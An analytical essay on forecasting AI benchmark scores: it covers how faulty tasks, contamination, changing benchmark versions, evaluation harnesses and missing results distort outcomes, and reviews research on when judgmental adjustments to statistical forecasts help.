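In its review of the survey, Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had capped scores at around 80%, partly because of the 5–10% estimate. OpenAI's later audit makes that doubt less convincing. Scores could still exceed 83.6%, however. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. Adding these to the 418 remaining tasks gives 449 of 500, or about 90%.

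OpenAI treats those 31 solutions as a sign of contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the tasks or their solutions. On one task, the tests require a parameter that the description never mentions, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, and nobody knows how much each affected the 80.9% score.

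### Tests that change after the forecast

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it released a corrected set. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

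Scores from before and after the correction aren't strictly comparable. If a third of the original problems are faulty, a model that solves 60% of the sound ones and gets no credit for the rest scores 40%. After the correction, the same model would score about 60%. A trend line through both scores would show rapid progress even though the model hadn't improved at mathematics.

The 40.7% score that resolved the survey's FrontierMath question came from the old, uncorrected problems. The same systems would probably have scored higher on the corrected ones, and the survey's nearly perfect median forecast of 40% would then have been too low. If a third of the old problems gave no credit for correct work, the highest possible score was about 67%, below the 75% that Epoch AI's reviewer had thought reasonable for the end of 2025.

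Two of the 43 problems in the corrected Tier 4 are public, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the private ones only. Each of the 41 private problems is worth about 2.4 percentage points, so a forecast of a Tier 4 score can't sensibly be more precise than that.

OSWorld changed while the survey's question about it was still open. According to Epoch AI, the maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and later changed another 10% of the instructions. About 10% of the tasks also rely on live data from the web, so their difficulty can change even if nobody edits them.

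There is no simple way to convert old OSWorld scores to new ones. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a market that copied the survey question, one participant compared systems tested on both versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 26–28% on the old version to about 36% on the new one, while the score of OpenAI's computer-using agent fell from 36% to about 31%. The participant argued that the new version shouldn't count. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, agreed at first and planned to estimate a score on the original version or cancel the question, but the traders later concluded that the new version did count.

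The reported outcome changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its review. The revision doubled the survey median's error, from 6.3 to 12.6 points. On Manifold, where traders bet on ranges of scores, the two figures fall into different ranges, so the revision determined which bets won. Traders had been confused about which entries counted, because the leaderboard's default view showed one category of model while the question allowed any AI system.

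### One model, several scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and published both results on the same day. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model has to select which notes to keep as it plays. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

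The harness affected the score more than how long the model reasoned. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A question on whether any model would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by that day could resolve either way unless it specified the harness.

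Other models show large gaps too.

| Model and benchmark | Score with one setup | Score with a stronger setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | about 33% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 62.3% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
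| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures come from Pimpale and colleagues, the other SWE-bench Verified figures from Brand and Denain, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures from OpenAI. A weaker setup isn't always fairer. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't use the tools in Epoch AI's harness, and a run in which the model can't call its tools is a poor measure of its programming ability.

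Harness differences affect the old scores used to fit a curve as well as the score the forecast is judged against. The two-point forecast started from GPT-4o's score of 33.2%. The same model scored 23% with another harness, and starting from that score would raise the forecast from 95% to 99% because the later rise would look steeper. Pimpale and colleagues kept the setup constant in their low-elicitation forecast, but their high-elicitation forecast mixes scores from many setups, which they acknowledge is a disadvantage.

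Readers and journalists also compare scores from different harnesses. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second figure came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same. With the standard harness for both models, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Developers also sometimes leave out tasks that don't run properly on their computers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for GPT-5. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks could score from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500. The actual effect is probably much smaller. When Epoch AI removed its own 16 problem tasks from another model's results, the score changed by only 0.1 points.

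### Scores that nobody measured

As with the models that METR hadn't tested, missing results favour low forecasts and the no-change baseline.

Partial results are harder to interpret. The survey asked for the best average score on the original seven RE-Bench tasks, but the 1.13 used to resolve the question covers only five. If Gemini 3 Pro had made no progress on the other two, its average over all seven would have been 0.81. If it had reached the estimated maximum on both, the average could have been as high as 1.53. The survey median of 1.1 looked almost perfect, but it could have been about 0.3 too high or 0.4 too low. It would still have been closer than the statistical forecast of 0.73 unless the model had averaged less than about 0.38 on the missing tasks.

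The survey's May 2025 progress update used even rougher data. Binksmith and colleagues estimated the current RE-Bench record by reading it off a graph, and that result also covered five tasks.

Developers can also abandon a benchmark while questions about it are still open. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. If they comply, a question about the highest score at the end of 2026 may resolve on an old result, even if newer models would do much better. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later reported that the best score on that benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

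Published scores can also change within hours. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed, according to TNW. The FrontierMath score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A forecast of 83% would have been nearly 5 points too low, 5 points too high, or exact, depending on when someone read the page.

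### What a question has to fix

To avoid these problems, the person writing a forecasting question has to settle several things in advance:

- the version of the benchmark, the tasks it includes, and what happens if someone corrects them;
- the harness, or a statement that any harness counts;
- the number of attempts and the amount of money or computation allowed;
- the source of the score, and which source takes priority if two disagree;
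- the time at which to read the score, with an archived copy as proof;
- what happens if nobody has run the whole test.

When sources report different scores for a model, question writers could follow the order of preference used by Zeng and Papailiopoulos. They take the developer's release announcement first, then its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks), then the technical report, the model's download page and finally public leaderboards. They warn that developers' own scores may be too favourable. A question writer could instead put independent results first, but would then have to wait for someone to produce them.

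The 2025 survey settled more of these points than most questions do, but its limits on repeated attempts differed between SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, so respondents had to read each benchmark's rules separately. Some of its rules were also hard to apply. A system's computation could cost no more than a human's wages for the same task, but OpenAI hadn't published the cost of o3's FrontierMath run, so Binksmith and colleagues had to guess the qualifying score from estimated costs. The OSWorld rules, as copied on Manifold, also allowed the organisers to adjust or disqualify scores inflated by contamination, although nobody can reliably calculate how large the adjustment should be.

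A question restricted to ARC Prize's standard harness is easy to resolve, but its result wouldn't have shown that the same model could finish nearly every game with better memory. A question that allows any harness covers more of what AI systems can do, but forecasters also have to predict how much work developers will put into their harnesses. I think it is better to ask the two questions separately, which is possible for ARC Prize's benchmark because the organization now plans to report both kinds of result.

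### Which errors forecasters could have foreseen

Harness gaps were the most foreseeable. By early 2025, forecasters could see that one model's score on SWE-bench Verified nearly doubled with a better agent. After OpenAI's July 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, they also knew that ARC-AGI-3 scores depended heavily on memory settings, but they had less reason to expect a 37-point gap.

Forecasters could also have expected some faulty tasks, but not a particular rate. OpenAI's original reviewers had rejected more than two-thirds of the candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that a few faulty ones remained. However, survey respondents read on the form that human annotators had verified the tasks to be "non-problematic", and both published estimates of the error rate came out after the survey and the statistical forecast. Contamination was also a known risk, because the tasks came from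 public code and half of them dated from 2020 or earlier.

Nobody could reasonably have predicted in January 2025 that OSWorld's maintainers would rewrite most of its tasks in July, or that the RE-Bench result would cover exactly five tasks, but a forecaster could have widened the range to allow for such surprises.

If a question does not specify the harness, a single number may be a poor forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks the score will be 60% with one harness and 98% with another, and that the organisers are equally likely to use either. Forecasting the average, 79%, guarantees an error of 19 points. Forecasting 60% or 98% gives the same expected error, but has an even chance of being exactly right. If the question accepts probabilities, the forecaster can put about half the probability near each score and little in between.

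## Evidence on adjusting statistical forecasts by judgment

Forecasters make a judgmental adjustment when they lower a trend line because a benchmark has faulty tasks, or raise it because a better harness has come out. There is little research on such adjustments to benchmark forecasts. But psychologists, economists and business researchers have studied judgment and formulas in other fields since the 1950s, and their results give some idea of which adjustments are likely to help.

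### Formulas against experts

The oldest of this research compares predictions that experts and formulas made from the same facts. A clinician might use a patient's history and test results to predict whether a treatment will work, while a formula makes the same prediction by adding up those facts with fixed weights. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons. The formula did at least as well as the expert in every one, even though many of the formulas weren't the best possible. Some formulas used clinicians' own impressions as inputs, so clinicians could be useful observers even if they were worse than simple arithmetic at combining their observations.

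Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl came to the same conclusion in 1989 from nearly 100 studies. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were clearly better in a third to almost half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

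Formulas have done less well in medical diagnosis. The few studies that compare diagnostic rules with doctors' judgment rarely find the rules better. Much of the difference between rules and doctors seems to come from how much evidence each requires for a positive diagnosis.

Meehl allowed one exception, for facts that are easy to verify, almost decisive, and too rare for a formula to have included. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

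Experts see exceptions to a formula too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula overturned more correct predictions than incorrect ones. Overruling a yes-or-no prediction helps only if the formula was wrong, so experts improve accuracy only if they overrule the formula in cases where it is wrong more than half the time. For a formula that is right 80% of the time, that is more than two and a half times its usual error rate.

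### Adjustments to sales forecasts

Companies usually combine the two methods when they forecast sales. Software makes a first forecast from past sales, and staff change it if they think they can improve it. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, studied this process at three manufacturers and a retailer. For each product and period they recorded the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales.

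| Company | Period | Forecasts | Share adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | Month | 5,165 | 63% |
| Food | Month | 2,360 | 92% |
| Household products | Month | 2,803 | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group | Week | 12,400 | 14% |
| Retailer, second product group | Week | 43,340 | 8% |

At each company, people from departments such as marketing, sales and production met to review and adjust the software's forecasts. They had information that the software didn't use, including plans for promotions, weather forecasts and news from customers. The median upward adjustment was 20% of the software's forecast at the manufacturers and 33% at the retailer. The median downward adjustment was 14% at the manufacturers and 27% at the retailer.

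*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009) reports that adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average at three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and they were more often in the wrong direction, with staff raising a forecast that was already too high.

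People probably make large adjustments when they have a strong reason, such as a promotion that starts next week, and that information improves the forecast, rather than the size of the change. Doubling every small adjustment would mostly increase the error those adjustments add.

The weakness of upward adjustments is consistent with wishful thinking, since high sales are good news for the people adjusting the forecasts. But part of the weakness could come from how error was measured. Fildes and colleagues used absolute percentage errors in their 2006 analysis, which penalize forecasts that are too high more heavily. Forecasting 200 units when 100 sell is an error of 100%, while forecasting 100 when 200 sell is an error of only 50%. This measure can't explain why upward adjustments more often went in the wrong direction.

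Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, conclude that the companies adjusted far too much, and ask readers whether halving the number of changes they make would reduce accuracy. In experiments that Fildes and colleagues review, people often saw patterns in random variation and adjusted forecasts even when they had no extra information, which may help explain why people make so many changes. Lim and O'Connor (1995) found that people kept adjusting while a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. When people had reliable information about a coming event, their adjustments usually improved accuracy.

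Economists who adjust their models also have a fairly good record. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compares four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models with three unadjusted models. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate overall. Adjustments also improved on the same model's unadjusted forecasts more often than not, though both comparisons had significant exceptions.

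### Exponential growth and flattened trends

People have particular trouble extending fast growth. In a 1975 experiment by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, participants saw a series that grew exponentially and estimated its later values. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give estimates below 10% of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

A simple example shows how an error that large can arise. A quantity grows from 10 to 30, 90 and 270 in successive years. Someone who expects it to keep rising by 180 a year, as it did in the last year, predicts 1,170 after five more years. If it instead keeps tripling every year, it reaches 65,610.

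The studies reviewed by Fildes and colleagues consistently found that people also flatten gentler trends, extending both rising and falling series less steeply than the data warrant. They flatten falling series more, apparently because they expect a reversal. A frontier score can't fall, so only the weaker effect, the one for rising series, applies to it.

The same habit can produce errors in either direction on a benchmark. An S-curve looks exponential near the bottom, so people who underestimate exponential growth will forecast too low. The curve slows down above 50%, so people who continue the latest rise will forecast too high. For example, if a score's logit rises by 1 per period, the score goes from 5% to 12% to 27%, but adding the last gain again gives 19% for the third period. Later, the score goes from 73% to 88% to 95%, but adding the last gain again gives 103%.

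Forecasts can be too low for reasons other than misjudging exponential growth. When Hypermind's forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH in 2021, the benchmark had only one record score, so there was no growth to misjudge. A clearer example comes from the 2025 AI Digest survey, in which the median respondent expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion. It reached $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found that many of the respondents who explained their answers had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, because revenue grew 4.8-fold. The respondents who tripled it were right to multiply but assumed too low a growth rate.

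The expert panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon were below the recent trend, but the experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, so the same doubt applies.

### How sales differ from benchmark scores

A sales planner gets far more practice than someone who forecasts benchmark scores. The pharmaceutical company's data contain about 24 forecasts for each of 213 products, and actual sales were known within a month. Someone forecasting year-end benchmark scores gets only a handful of results a year, and the same few models determine most of them. That forecaster would need decades to learn from experience whether their upward adjustments are usually too large.

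The statistical forecasts are also worse for AI benchmarks. The formulas in Meehl's review were based on many past cases with known outcomes, and the companies' software used a long sales history for each product. A line through two or three record scores is based on far less data, so judgment has more room to improve on it. The research on formulas and experts therefore doesn't show that people should defer to such a line, but it does give a reason to distrust their confidence when they overrule it.

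Sales planners also have inside information. Many of the events they adjust for are their own company's decisions, and the people who made them may be in the meeting. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer's employee who knows which benchmark the next model will target. Outsiders have to guess, and the developer can change its plans after they make their forecasts, for example by working harder on a test that has started to attract attention or by no longer reporting scores on it.

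The preference for downward adjustments doesn't apply to AI benchmarks either, because forecasts of them have been both too high and too low. In 2025, lowering the forecasts would have improved accuracy on SWE-bench Verified but worsened it on Cybench. The finding most likely to transfer is that an adjustment needs to be based on specific information, because it also held in the experiments and doesn't depend on anything peculiar to sales.

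### Steinhardt's forecasts of July 2022

Jacob Steinhardt's forecasts of MATH and MMLU for June 2023 are the best documented case of someone adjusting a benchmark trend. He recorded his starting trends, each adjustment and his reasons in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. The forecasting took one hour with his research group, who listed considerations, looked up data, made first forecasts, then discussed and revised them.

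| Stage | MATH | Error (points) | MMLU | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend at its past pace | 85.1% | 15.5 | 89% | 2.6 |
| Trend with a slowdown | 71% | 1.4 | 85% | 1.4 |
| First overall median | 71% | 1.4 | 83% | 3.4 |
| Final median | 73% | 3.4 | 82% | 4.4 |
| Outcome | 69.6% | | 86.4% | |

Steinhardt expected a slowdown because scores on many earlier language tests had jumped soon after release and then risen more slowly. MATH had just had such a jump, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier pace. Several teams had already worked on MMLU, and he thought its period of easy gains was over, so he slowed that trend only to 75%. MATH then rose by 19.3 points in a year, which he put at about 55% of the earlier pace.

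He checked the MATH figure by listing what could make the next model better. Replacing majority vote with a better way of choosing among many answers could easily add 8 points and might add 25. More training on mathematical text might add 5, better-written reasoning 3 to 5, and a better-trained base model 4. Including a few smaller items, he expected a total gain of about 21 points if a large organisation tried to improve the score, and this also gave 71%.

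He then estimated the chance that nobody would make real progress. Leading language models had appeared at a rate of about 1.7 a year. If they arrive at random, the probability of none in a year is

P(0) = e^(−1.7) ≈ 18%

For papers aimed at mathematics, he assumed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none in a year. If the two were independent, the chance of neither would be 6%. He raised it to 12% because a year without one is more likely to lack the other too, and because a new model's developers might not test it on MATH.

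The forecaster's last changes were smaller, and all of them increased the error. He raised his MATH median by 2 points because Metaculus forecasters expected 74%. On MMLU, his list of possible improvements suggested only 79%, so he lowered his median from 85% to 83%, and then to 82% to allow for a year without new models. As at the four companies, one large adjustment with a clear reason produced most of the improvement, and the small ones made the forecasts slightly worse. But this evidence comes from one forecaster and two outcomes, and differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be luck.

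His ranges were so wide that the small changes were unimportant. For MATH, he gave a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the actual MMLU score fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast for that benchmark.

Steinhardt also checked his reasons afterwards, in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics. He attributes roughly 4 points of the gain to a better balance between the model's size and its training data, 5 to its greater size, 2 to more data and 8 to training on step-by-step solutions, and he subtracts 1 because the model had less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. (These add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual rise.)

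The list was therefore only partly right. He had mentioned better reasoning, but was probably thinking of better prompts rather than further training. He forgot that a larger model usually learns from more text, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. The improvement he considered most promising, a better way of choosing among answers, added about 10 points, but that result didn't count because the rules excluded the training data it used. Had it counted, the record would have been about 80%, near his 70th percentile and 7 points above his median.

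A slowdown to 60% also shouldn't become a general rule. The next table applies that slowdown in hindsight to two of the earlier two-point lines, measuring the pace in logits.

| Benchmark, end of 2025 | Line at full pace | Line at 60% of the pace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, without o3 | 95% | 86% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 54% | 41% | 72.6% |

The slowdown removes almost two-thirds of the error on SWE-bench Verified but makes the OSWorld forecast much worse. Steinhardt slowed the MATH trend because a single model had just raised the record by more than 40 points. There had been no such jump on OSWorld, so his argument wouldn't have applied to it.

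### When averaging works

Averaging a person's forecast with a statistical one avoids having to decide which reasons for adjustment are good enough. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), by Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch, tests combinations of a simple statistical model and a manager in five business forecasting situations. The combination always did better than either alone. On average, its R², the share of variation that a forecast explains, was 0.09 (16%) higher than that of the better of the two alone, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. Blattberg and Hoch also assess the simplest combination, which gives the model and the manager equal weight.

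This works when the model and the manager make different mistakes. A model weighs the facts in its database consistently, while a manager may know something that the database lacks. If their errors are e₁ and e₂, counted as positive when the forecast is too high, the error of the average is

(e₁ + e₂) / 2

When the two forecasts err in opposite directions, averaging them cancels some of the error, and the average is more accurate than both as long as the larger error is less than three times the smaller one. When they err in the same direction, the average's error is between theirs, so it can't be more accurate than the better forecast.

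Both cases occur among the benchmark forecasts. The table combines Hypermind's medians with Steinhardt's trends at full pace for 2023, and the survey medians with the statistical forecasts for 2025.

| Question | Human forecast (error) | Statistical forecast (error) | Average (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2023 | 64.1% (−5.5) | 85.1% (+15.5) | 74.6% (+5.0) |
| MMLU, 2023 | 72.5% (−13.9) | 89% (+2.6) | 80.8% (−5.6) |
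| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 88% (+7.1) | 87% (+6.1) | 87.5% (+6.6) |
| Cybench, 2025 | 62% (−20) | 66% (−16) | 64% (−18) |

In 2023, the Hypermind crowd's forecasts were too low on both benchmarks, and the trend extrapolations were too high. Averaging the two reduces the mean error to 5.3 points, from more than 9 for either alone. On MMLU, the average is still less accurate than the trend alone, because Hypermind's error was more than five times the trend's.

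In 2025 the survey and the statistical forecast erred in the same direction on both benchmarks, so averaging them couldn't correct the error they shared. The average has a smaller error than the survey but a larger one than the statistical forecast, as would any other weighted average with positive weights. Averaging would still have given some protection to a forecaster who didn't know which method to trust, since it avoids the larger of the two errors.

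The correlation between errors shows how much to expect in general. Suppose two unbiased methods have equally large typical errors with correlation ρ. The typical error of their average is then √((1 + ρ)/2) times that of either one. This is 71% if the errors are independent and 97% if the correlation is 0.9. If one method is worse than the other, the average beats the better one only when the ratio of their typical errors is below

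√(3 + ρ²) − ρ

The limit is 1.73 for independent errors but only 1.05 for errors with a correlation of 0.9. Methods that depend on the same recent models and the same pace of progress may well have errors this closely correlated, and then averaging the better forecast with even a slightly worse one is less accurate than using the better forecast alone.

Forecasters can reduce the overlap by writing down their own estimates before they look at a fitted curve. A person who answers 88% just after reading that the trend points to 87% adds very little to the statistical forecast. Two forecasts can be averaged only if they refer to the same quantity, so the two RE-Bench forecasts can't be averaged because they assumed different levels of elicitation.

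### Adjustments that the evidence can justify

Adjustments for a result that is missing from the data come closest to Meehl's broken leg. If a developer has announced a score that meets the question's rules, the record can't end up lower, and any forecast below it is simply wrong. Weaker evidence of the same kind can also be useful. In July 2022 the MMLU record was Chinchilla's 67.5%, but Minerva was far better on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. Steinhardt calculated what a model with both strengths would score:

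67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

For this reason, he thought Hypermind's median of 72.5% for the following June was too low. A commenter on his post reported that Google's Flan-PaLM had already reached 75.2% in an October 2022 paper. Flan-PaLM used a different method, additional training, but the calculation had correctly shown that a score in the mid-seventies was achievable.

A result missing from the data should change a forecast's starting level more than its pace of growth, or the forecast will repeat the error of the SWE-bench Verified trend lines that included o3. Forecasters should also check whether the result meets the question's rules, since the survey's organisers decided that o3's didn't.

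A known ceiling on benchmark scores justifies lowering any forecast above it. Some survey respondents predicted more than the estimated maximum of 1.82 on RE-Bench, and Epoch AI suspects that they hadn't considered the limit. But the evidence for a ceiling has to exist when the forecast is made. Before the audits of SWE-bench Verified, a forecaster could justify subtracting a few points for faulty tasks, but not capping the forecast at 84%.

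A new training method is the hardest case, because forecasters usually know the direction of its effect but not the size. The best way to estimate the size is from trials on the same benchmark or a similar one. Without them, the forecaster can follow Steinhardt and estimate how much each possible improvement would add and how likely someone is to use it before the deadline. He gave a 65% chance that a developer would combine the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva, for a gain of 6.7 points. If nothing else were uncertain, the expected gain would be 0.65 × 6.7, or 4.4 points, but the median forecast would include all 6.7, because the improvement is more likely than not. He gave only a 20% chance to a model that scored higher by looking up general knowledge, which shouldn't move the median much but is a reason to put more probability on high scores.
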